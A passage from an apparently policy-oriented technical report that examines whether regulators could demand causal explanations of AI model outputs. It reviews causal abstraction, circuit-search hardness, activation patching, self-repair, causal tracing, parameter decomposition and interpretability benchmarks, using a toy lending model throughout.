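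Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Beckers compares twelve formal definitions. If a statute required companies to identify what "caused" an output without defining the term, courts would have to choose among them.

### Several accounts of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can fit the same neural network. An explanation may also be ambiguous because different circuits reproduce the same behaviour, as $a$ alone and $b$ alone both reproduce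 the refusal. One circuit may have several interpretations, and one algorithm may fit several parts of the network equally well.

Even a network small enough to check by hand can have several interpretations. Suppose a bank wants to flag files in which only one of two documents, the application form or the credit register, mentions a debt. The network's two inputs record whether each document mentions one. Hidden neuron $h_1$ outputs 1 if at least one document does, and $h_2$ outputs 1 if both do. The network flags the file if $h_1 - h_2 \geq 1$.

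| Form mentions debt | Register mentions debt | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | No |

One analyst says that the network checks whether either document mentions a debt and whether both do, then flags the file if only the first check succeeds. Her colleague says that it counts the mentions and flags the file if the count is one. A third analyst says that the two hidden neurons together already contain the answer and that the last step just reads it out. All three accounts predict every output correctly. They are also consistent with the results of experiments that change the hidden neurons, as long as each analyst groups the neurons as her account does. For the counting account, $h_1$ and $h_2$ must be treated as a pair.

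A fourth analyst might say that the network checks whether only the form mentions a debt, then whether only the register does, and flags the file if either is true. This account also predicts every output, but it is wrong about this network because the hidden neurons have the same values in the second and third rows of the table. From that point on, the network cannot distinguish a debt on the form from a debt in the register. Looking inside the network therefore rules out this account, which outside testing could not do, but leaves the other three.

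### Causal abstraction and its permissiveness

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this kind of test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as an attempt to show that the network, a low-level causal model, is consistent with the researchers' proposed algorithm, a high-level one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a common language for most methods in mechanistic interpretability, including activation patching and circuit analysis.

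The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst writes the explanation as an algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as "number of documents that mention a debt".
2. She chooses a mapping that locates each variable in the network. The mapping converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, in a way that can be reversed, and assigns separate groups of coordinates to separate variables.
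3. She runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. She copies the coordinates for one variable from the source run into the base run, converts them back into activations and lets the network finish.
4. She makes the same swap in the algorithm.
5. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The resulting percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy.

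A test of the counting account can use a base file in which neither document mentions a debt and a source file in which only the form mentions one. Copying the count from the source into the base changes it from 0 to 1, so the algorithm flags the base file. When the analyst copies $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ from the source in the network, the network flags the base file too. With a large language model, researchers in practice aim for an approximate match between the algorithm and the model, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

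Much depends on the mapping in step 2. The strictest choice is to require each variable to have its own neurons. Most researchers allow linear mappings, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require even that, and Sutter and colleagues examined what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as the analyst likes. They proved that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, provided that five conditions hold:

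- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer retains enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task, so that it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The fourth analyst's account of the flagging network is consistent with the theorem because that network violates the theorem's second condition. A transformer is less likely to violate it. Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer almost surely satisfies the condition if its numbers have unlimited precision.

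The theorem is less surprising given what an elaborate enough mapping can do. If a layer still contains the whole input in some form, such a mapping can decode the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and write back activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The explanation then fits because of what the mapping computes, and it would also fit a network that worked quite differently.

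Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find such mappings in practice, using open language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which two people are introduced and one then gives something to the other, whose name is the correct continuation. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names recurred. They trained a reversible neural network with up to eight layers for the mapping.

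The mapping scored 100 percent on held-out examples even for untrained models, which had random parameters and could not do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer mapping gave near-perfect scores at every stage. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately at the end of training than at the start. Linear mappings, by contrast, approached a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

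The flexible mappings did not work for every algorithm. In a second experiment, a small network compared pairs of inputs, a task with only two possible answers. Flexible mappings scored over 80 percent for one algorithm even before training, but every kind of mapping stayed at about 50 percent for another. The researchers attribute the low scores to the limited capacity of the mapping they used, since the information appeared to be present in the network.

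This matters for a disclosure rule because a high score sounds like proof. A lender's model might have learned to rely on postcodes that happen to go with heavy debts. The company could propose an algorithm based on the ratio of debt to income, train a flexible mapping, and truthfully report a score close to 100 percent. The algorithm would have to reproduce the model's recommendations on the test files, which limits what the company could claim, but the score would not show that the model used that algorithm. A regulator could ask the company to train a mapping for an untrained copy of the model too. If the untrained copy scored equally high, the original score would be no evidence about what the trained model had learned.

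The most common remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This makes the test informative again, as the Pythia results show, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they do not always. Another remedy is to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers tried this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations, by measuring how much a probe could memorise, reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, or favouring the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate over how to make this trade-off never produced a solution.

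Another option is to require the mapping to work on new kinds of input. This would help somewhat, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. But the untrained models passed a test on held-back examples, so the new inputs would have to differ substantially from those used to train the mapping.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

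Even if everyone agreed on the criteria, someone would still have to find an explanation that met them. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard this is for multi-layer perceptrons, which are built like a transformer's feed-forward blocks. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the output when everything else is removed. The whole network meets this definition, so the useful question is whether a small circuit does too.

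The brute-force approach is infeasible at commercial scale. The 70-billion-parameter model from the loan example has about 2.6 million neuron activations per token, which allow about $4 \times 10^{57}$ different sets of ten. A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such questions are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of these in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

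| Question about one output | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Do $k$ or fewer neurons reproduce it on their own? | Intractable |
| Does removing some set of $k$ or fewer neurons change it? | Intractable |
| Can $k$ or fewer neurons, with activations copied from this run, produce it on other given inputs? | Intractable |
| Do $k$ or fewer neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | Intractable |
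| Does it survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given group? | Intractable in general, manageable if the group is small |
| What is one sufficient circuit, and one neuron that this circuit cannot do without? | Tractable |

Finding the smallest circuit that is sufficient for one output is intractable in the worst case, and making the network shallower does not change that. Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest does not help either, at least under the five notions of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Finding a small circuit that is sufficient for all possible inputs is harder still, so a regulator who asks about one output is asking an easier question than one who asks how the model works in general.

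These proofs concern the worst case, and the problems may be easier in practice. Some of the questions about single outputs can be translated into a standard logic problem, which existing software can often solve even when it is hard in theory. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. The search is also much smaller if a regulator suspects specific neurons. For a group of 12, there are only 4,096 combinations to remove, and the company could test every one.

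Of the questions in the table, the tractable one in the last row is closest to what existing tools answer. An analyst can delete neurons one by one until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining neurons form a sufficient circuit, which would no longer produce the output without the restored neuron. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal because it may still contain many superfluous neurons. They argue that a widely used automated method by Conmy and colleagues, which removes components whose loss has little effect, finds interesting circuits because it is well suited to this easier problem. They think this also explains why the method's results vary so much between tasks and settings.

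In the two-neuron lending model, the result depends on which neuron the analyst deletes first. If he starts with the postcode neuron, the model still refuses the loan and only the repayments neuron remains; the reverse order leaves the postcode neuron. Both results are correct answers to the tractable question. A company that had to report one sufficient circuit could therefore choose which explanation the regulator receives by choosing the order of deletion.

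### Explanations simpler than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes a more sweeping argument, which he applies directly to regulation. He treats the model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that imitates it. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. His central theorem states that, for some constant $c$,

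$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

The proof is short. If $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ would be less complex than assumed. The theorem almost certainly applies to any explanation a person could read. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, while 70 billion weights at two bytes each are about 1.1 trillion bits. A network can probably be compressed to some extent, but almost certainly not to a single page.

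Rao argues from this that no framework can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error at the same time, which he calls a regulatory impossibility result. He suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction.

The theorem is sound, but it does not support that conclusion. It guarantees one input on which the explanation is wrong, and a language model has an astronomical number of possible inputs. The one it gets wrong could be gibberish that no bank would submit. To argue that the error matters, Rao relies on a lower bound equal to the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs. He says that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity widens, but this bound doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If the outputs are probabilities, the smallest difference could be a rounding error. If they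 are "approve" and "decline", the bound concerns only the worst single case and doesn't measure how common such cases are.

Rao's one result about frequent errors is too strong as stated. Rao claims that for functions that assign a random yes or no to every input, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. But a program could store 60 percent of the answers and give the more common remaining answer for every other input, and it would be wrong at most 20 percent of the time. A weaker version holds for much shorter explanations, but it still assumes random answers, and a trained lending model is useful because its answers are not random.

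A rule may also require an explanation of a single output. If a model declines one loan application, the function "always decline" matches its output and is about as simple as a function can be, but it is worthless as an explanation. Rao's definition requires only behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the outputs match, so his theorem has little bearing on whether a company could give an accurate causal account of one refusal.

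A more useful explanation would cover the applicant's file and similar files, so that she could see what would have changed the result. Rao argues that such local explanations can be far simpler than global ones. His proof works for a group of files so similar that the model's answer barely changes among them. For a wider group, the proof divides the files into regions with one answer each, but doesn't count the space needed to store those answers. Local explanations may well be simpler in practice, but the proof doesn't establish by how much.

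The argument counts against a law that would require complete and simple explanations of everything a model does, but Article 13 doesn't require them. Rao himself recommends that a rule specify the purpose of an explanation, the inputs it must cover and the error it may contain. This is good advice, but a regulator would have to find out by experiment whether a given combination was feasible, because there is no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity.

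### Valid explanations at different levels

One reply to these results is that scientists can usually explain the same event in more than one way. An engineer might say that a tyre burst because the air inside became too hot and the pressure rose. A physicist could describe molecules striking the rubber harder and more often. The two explanations are compatible because the pressure is the combined effect of those impacts.

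The first three accounts of the flagging network are related in this way. Anyone who knows whether either document mentions a debt, and whether both do, can work out the count, and from the count, the answer. The accounts differ in how much detail they keep, and a regulator can accept any that has enough for her purpose. If she wants to predict which files the bank will flag, or to check that a correction will work, she needs an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets engineers change it as intended. She can test for either, and the explanation does not have to be unique.

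By contrast, the two explanations of the loan refusal, "her repayments were too high" and "she lives in the wrong postcode", are at the same level of detail, and neither can be worked out from the other. Either factor was enough to produce the refusal. If the law forbids lenders to use postcodes, the choice of explanation decides whether the bank has broken it, and the company has an obvious interest in reporting the first. Appealing to different levels of explanation here would only help the company justify its choice.

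The regulator can avoid the problem by asking whether the postcode would have been enough for a refusal without the high repayments, which is a narrower question than what caused the refusal. In the toy model, the analyst sets $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ alone, and the refusal stands. This result doesn't depend on which circuit the company prefers or which version of the Halpern-Pearl definition a court might adopt.

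A real model has no neuron labelled "postcode", and finding the components that play that role may be the hardest part. But the regulator can test for the same thing without looking inside the model. She submits the file twice with low repayments, first with the original postcode and then with a different one. If the model refuses the first and approves the second, the original postcode was enough on its own to cause a refusal. Changing one fact at a time in the original file would have missed this, just as disabling one neuron at a time did.

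## Experiments that change activations and weights

To find out which parts of a real model respond to a postcode, researchers change numbers inside the model and measure how the output changes. They need the model's weights to do this. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the most powerful models are often proprietary, so only their developers can use most of these methods on them. Outsiders therefore work mainly on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

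### Activation patching

The basic experiment, activation patching, compares how one model handles two prompts that differ in a single respect.

1. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and saves the activations. The right continuation is "Mary".
2. She runs it on a corrupted prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to". Now the right continuation is "John".
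3. She runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute their results from the altered value.
4. She measures how far the output has moved back towards "Mary".

The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3.5 means that the model considers "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John", since $e^{3.5} \approx 33$. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score of a component $k$ as

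$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where $F$ is the chosen measure, $M$ is the model and $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and that patching one attention head raises the second figure to −1.4. The head's score is then −1.4 − (−3.5) = 2.1, or 30 percent of the gap of 7 between the two prompts. It evidently carries a good deal of the information about who is giving the drink.

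Patching in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, can give a different answer. In the lending model where either of two neurons was enough for a refusal, suppose the corrupted file makes both neurons output 0 and the model approves. Restoring either neuron brings the refusal back, so both get a high score. If the analyst instead overwrites one neuron in the original run, the refusal stands, so both score zero. In a model that needed both neurons for a refusal, restoring one would score zero and overwriting one would score high. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss neurons that contribute to the refusal.

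A high score shows that the component carries some of the difference between those two prompts. It doesn't measure what the prompts have in common, such as whatever makes the model predict a name at this point in the sentence. Lan and colleagues add that some ways of corrupting a prompt produce activations the model doesn't normally have, which can give high scores to components that play no real part. They also note that high scores for all the components in a set don't show that each one is necessary. To show that, the analyst has to remove them from the set one at a time and check that the match with the full model gets worse every time.

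### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the sentence about Mary and John. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The researchers called the task indirect object identification and chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it. The procedure lists the names so far, drops any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains.

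GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 generated sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model. The gap may come from different scoring methods, because "Mary" can have a higher logit than "John" and still rank below a word such as "the".

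Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a refinement called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along the direct routes to a chosen target. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. They first identified the heads that directly affected the answer, then the heads that fed into those, and so on back to the input. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads.

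| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push the logit of "Mary" down |
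| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

They tested the roles separately. For example, they checked whether the name movers copy names by calculating what each of these heads would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself.

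To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers set every head outside it to its average activation over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference, but such a figure can be a misleading measure of how good an explanation is. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Yet the smaller circuit was the worse explanation. When the researchers removed the same heads from it and from the full model, the model's performance fell much less, so the model must have been using heads that the smaller circuit left out.

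The 26-head circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one type at a time. They then searched for the most damaging combination to remove, building it one head at a time. For some of these combinations, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. They acknowledge that their circuit fails the most demanding tests.

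The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake, however. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers say that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, but the result is still evidence that the circuit describes something the model does.

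Wang and colleagues did not analyse the feed-forward blocks, which are a large part of the network. Disabling all of these blocks after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. When they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. The task also had a known solution and a one-word answer, whereas nobody can write down in advance the procedure by which a model should weigh a loan file.

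### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they disabled all three known name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads started copying the name instead. An analyst who relied on this ablation alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they are the main source of the answer when the model runs normally.

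The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The ablation effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also disrupts the later layers that use the missing information. In one example, after they removed the attention heads in layer 18,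 those in layer 20 contributed more than before.

Compensation can also come from components that were lowering the answer's score. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the scores of names that other heads have already copied. Without the name movers, these two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the answer's score by less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to them.

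Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the ablation reveals less than half of what the head contributed.

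They ran this test on a million tokens with Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and found self-repair for many heads in that model and in others. The amount of self-repair varied enormously from one token to the next, even for the same head, so analysts can't correct for it by a constant amount. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model's prediction improved after it lost a head that had been helping.

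Some of this repair requires no backup component at all. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which raises all the positive logits a little. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

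$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2 percent change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

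Self-repair would weaken any rule that defined an output's cause as the components whose removal changes it, much as the two lending neurons defeat the but-for test. The regulator could ask for direct effects as well, which self-repair doesn't distort. But a direct effect measures only what a component adds directly to the output, so it would miss the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where other heads attend. She could also ask the company to hold all later components at their original activations during the ablation. That would prevent them from compensating, but it would also block the ablated component's real influence on them.

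### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

All these experiments change activations, but the regulator asked about parameters. A natural way to connect the two is to find the layer where an activation matters and conclude that that layer's weights are responsible. Researchers tested this inference on factual knowledge.

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing in their 2022 paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle" with confidence. They then restored activations from a run without the noise, at one place after another. Restoring the output of the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last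 token of "Space Needle", was especially effective at bringing back "Seattle". They inferred that these blocks look up facts about the subject. To support this, they showed that changing a single weight matrix in this region could make the model state a different fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where a fact is stored. If it does, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is strongest. Working mainly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they traced individual facts and edited them at different layers. They found almost no relationship between the tracing effect and the success of an edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer alone predicted success almost as well as the layer and the tracing result together. The researchers also tried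 other versions of the editing task, in case the original was a poor match for tracing. Across these versions, adding the tracing results explained at most a few percent more of the variation in success than the choice of layer alone.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different questions. Causal tracing shows that information about the Space Needle passes through certain activations on its way to the answer, but not that the weights at that point supplied it, since an earlier layer may have added it to the residual stream. A successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer. Those weights may still have played no part in producing the original answer, because the edit may add something new that overrides it. For example, an engineer could make the loan model approve everyone by altering its last layer, even if much earlier layers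 did all the processing of postcodes.

A regulator should be careful about accepting a repair as an explanation. If a company changes some weights and the unlawful refusals stop, it has shown that the repair works on the cases it tested. The company may still be wrong about which weights caused the refusals, and the old mechanism could remain in the model and affect untested files.

### Splitting the weights into parts

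Parameter decomposition analyses a network's weights directly by splitting them into parts that add up to the original weights. It looks for a split in which each input needs only a few parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the case for the method, which is that if training builds mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, published the first version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. An automated training process adjusts the parts to meet three goals:

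- All the parts together must add up to the original weights.
- For any input, the few most influential parts must reproduce the network's output on their own.
- Each part must be as simple as possible, which means involving few layers and few directions within each weight matrix.

The researchers tested the method on three toy networks built for tasks with a known structure. One had to store more properties of its input than it had internal dimensions, another had to compute more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three, with small errors. But each part contained as many numbers as the whole network, so splitting a model with 67 million parameters into 10,000 parts would take 670 billion numbers. The method also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the researchers had to specify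 how many parts an input would typically use, which nobody knows for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed these obstacles. They made each part the simplest kind of matrix, which is the product of two lists of numbers. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, such a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. They also replaced the estimate of influence with a test by ablation. A small additional network assigns each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for the input at hand, and the training process multiplies the part by

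$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and a part with an importance of 0 may be weakened by any amount or removed. The output must stay the same whatever $r$ turns out to be. Since the training process also penalises high importance, a part should get a high score only if the network needs it. This version recovered the mechanisms of the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones, but these were still toys.

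In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. Their main change was to test the parts with the most damaging ablations an algorithm can find, as well as with random ones. The damaging ablations matter because two parts can cancel out. If one raises the logit of "decline" by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, and an analyst who removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together will wrongly conclude that neither matters. A search for damaging combinations will remove only one of them.

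Their analysis of the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows the difference. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers first looked for the smallest set of parts that would produce "her" with everything else removed, and found a set of six. These parts are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. With only these six parts, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895. The same six also work for "The lady lost her crown".

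The six parts do not fully explain the prediction. When the algorithm searched for damaging ways to weaken or remove the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress other processes that would predict different words. When the researchers required the set to withstand such attacks, it grew to 150 parts, and even then an attack reduced the probability to 0.443. They traced only the strongest connections among the 150 and did not try to understand the rest.

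The small set also outscored the model it was supposed to explain, 0.895 to 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues take such scores as further evidence that small sets found this way misdescribe what the model computes. They think the same flaw probably affects a large share of published circuits, because most researchers check a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way. In another of their examples, the model has to close an angle bracket. Removing a group of attention parts from the full model cut the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same group from their circuit and tested it in the usual way, the probability stayed at almost exactly 1.

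A stricter test is hard to design because nobody knows how strict it should be. A search that runs long enough can break almost any explanation by combining tiny, accidental effects of parts that play no role in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but they suggest requiring only as much robustness as the intended use demands. A rule would then have to specify how hard an examiner may try to show that an explanation is wrong.

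They also used their decomposition to edit the model by hand. They found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed what it writes to the residual stream, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with small, conventionally trained adjustments to the same matrix. An adjustment trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers call the emoticon case cherry-picked because the model had a few parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Given the findings of Hase and colleagues, a successful edit is weak evidence about causes. This one is somewhat more informative than most because the researchers chose the part for its apparent role and predicted the effect of changing it.

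The 2026 work also bears on whether explanations should refer to parameters or to features. The researchers compared their parameter parts with transcoders, substitute networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward blocks using features that are mostly inactive. When each method was trained in its standard way, the parameter parts reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active pieces. That advantage disappeared when both were trained for the same goal, although the parameter parts still held up better when the test differed from the training goal. The comparison used only one small model and doesn't settle the question.

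### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to analyze from the start. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on computer code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread one task over thousands of weights.

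To find a circuit, the researchers removed as many components as they could while the model still performed a given task well, fixing each removed component at its average activation. On a set of simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the quotation. This is the closest anyone has come to what the regulator literally asked for, because a person can follow the circuit from individual weights.

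Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. They have not scaled these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to read. A bank could not use a model of this size to assess a loan file written in ordinary language. The researchers have also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary model to help explain the ordinary one, but they describe these results as preliminary. Because they removed components in one fixed way, the criticism by Bushnaq and colleagues may also apply to their circuits, although a sparse network has fewer places where a process could go unnoticed.

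### Checking the methods against known answers

Researchers can't look up the true explanation of a commercial model's output, so they also test their methods on networks for which they know the answer, such as the toy networks used for parameter decomposition. *InterpBench*, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, contains small transformers trained so that chosen components carry out a known algorithm while the others have no effect on the result. A method that finds circuits should identify only the chosen components.

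*MIB*, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines one such model with several ordinary ones, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Its tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One part tests whether a method can find the components and connections that matter most for a task. In the ordinary models, where the true circuit is unknown, this part scores circuits of different sizes by how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour. The other part uses the swaps described under causal abstraction to test whether a method can locate a particular variable in the activations, such as the position of the right answer in a list.

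In the first part, the best methods either estimated the effect of each connection from gradients or trained a mask to decide which connections to keep. In the second, the best method learned where the variable is from examples of what each swap should do. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into recognisable concepts, did no better than plain neurons. The best method in the second part is of limited use to a regulator because someone must first specify which variable to look for. A regulator could use it to test a suspicion that a model uses postcodes, but not to discover a factor that nobody had thought of.

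These benchmarks can show that a method fails, but they are weaker evidence that a successful method will work elsewhere. A planted circuit is probably simpler than one that arises in ordinary training, with fewer backup components and less overlap between functions. In the ordinary models, a high score means that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when components are removed using the benchmark's method, and the six parts behind "her" would also have passed such a test.

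The tasks are also much shorter than a real recommendation. Orgad and colleagues observe that many mechanistic studies of language models examine only the prediction of a single token, while people use these models to write long texts. The loan model might write several paragraphs about the applicant before writing "decline". An analysis of that one word could correctly trace it to an earlier sentence calling her income unstable, but the regulator would still not know why the model wrote that sentence.

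## Whether two analysts reach the same explanation

Suppose the company files an explanation of the loan refusal, and the regulator hires a second analyst to check it. He has the same model and software but makes different, reasonable choices about how to use them. If he arrives at an incompatible explanation, the regulator cannot tell which to believe. Several research teams have measured how much such choices change the result, but on models much smaller than a bank would use.

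### One behaviour and 15,840 sets of choices

The most direct test comes from Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint by a single author dated 12 August 2026. It uses GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John, for which Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit. An analyst who searches for such a circuit with automated software has to choose:

- the method that scores each edge, meaning each connection that carries one component's output to another (seven options)
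- what to put in place of the activations on the removed edges (seven options)
- how to corrupt the prompts that supply some of those replacements (four options)
- the metric that compares the circuit with the full model (four options)
- the threshold that decides how many edges to keep (three options)
- the version of the prompts (two options)
- the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts (five options)

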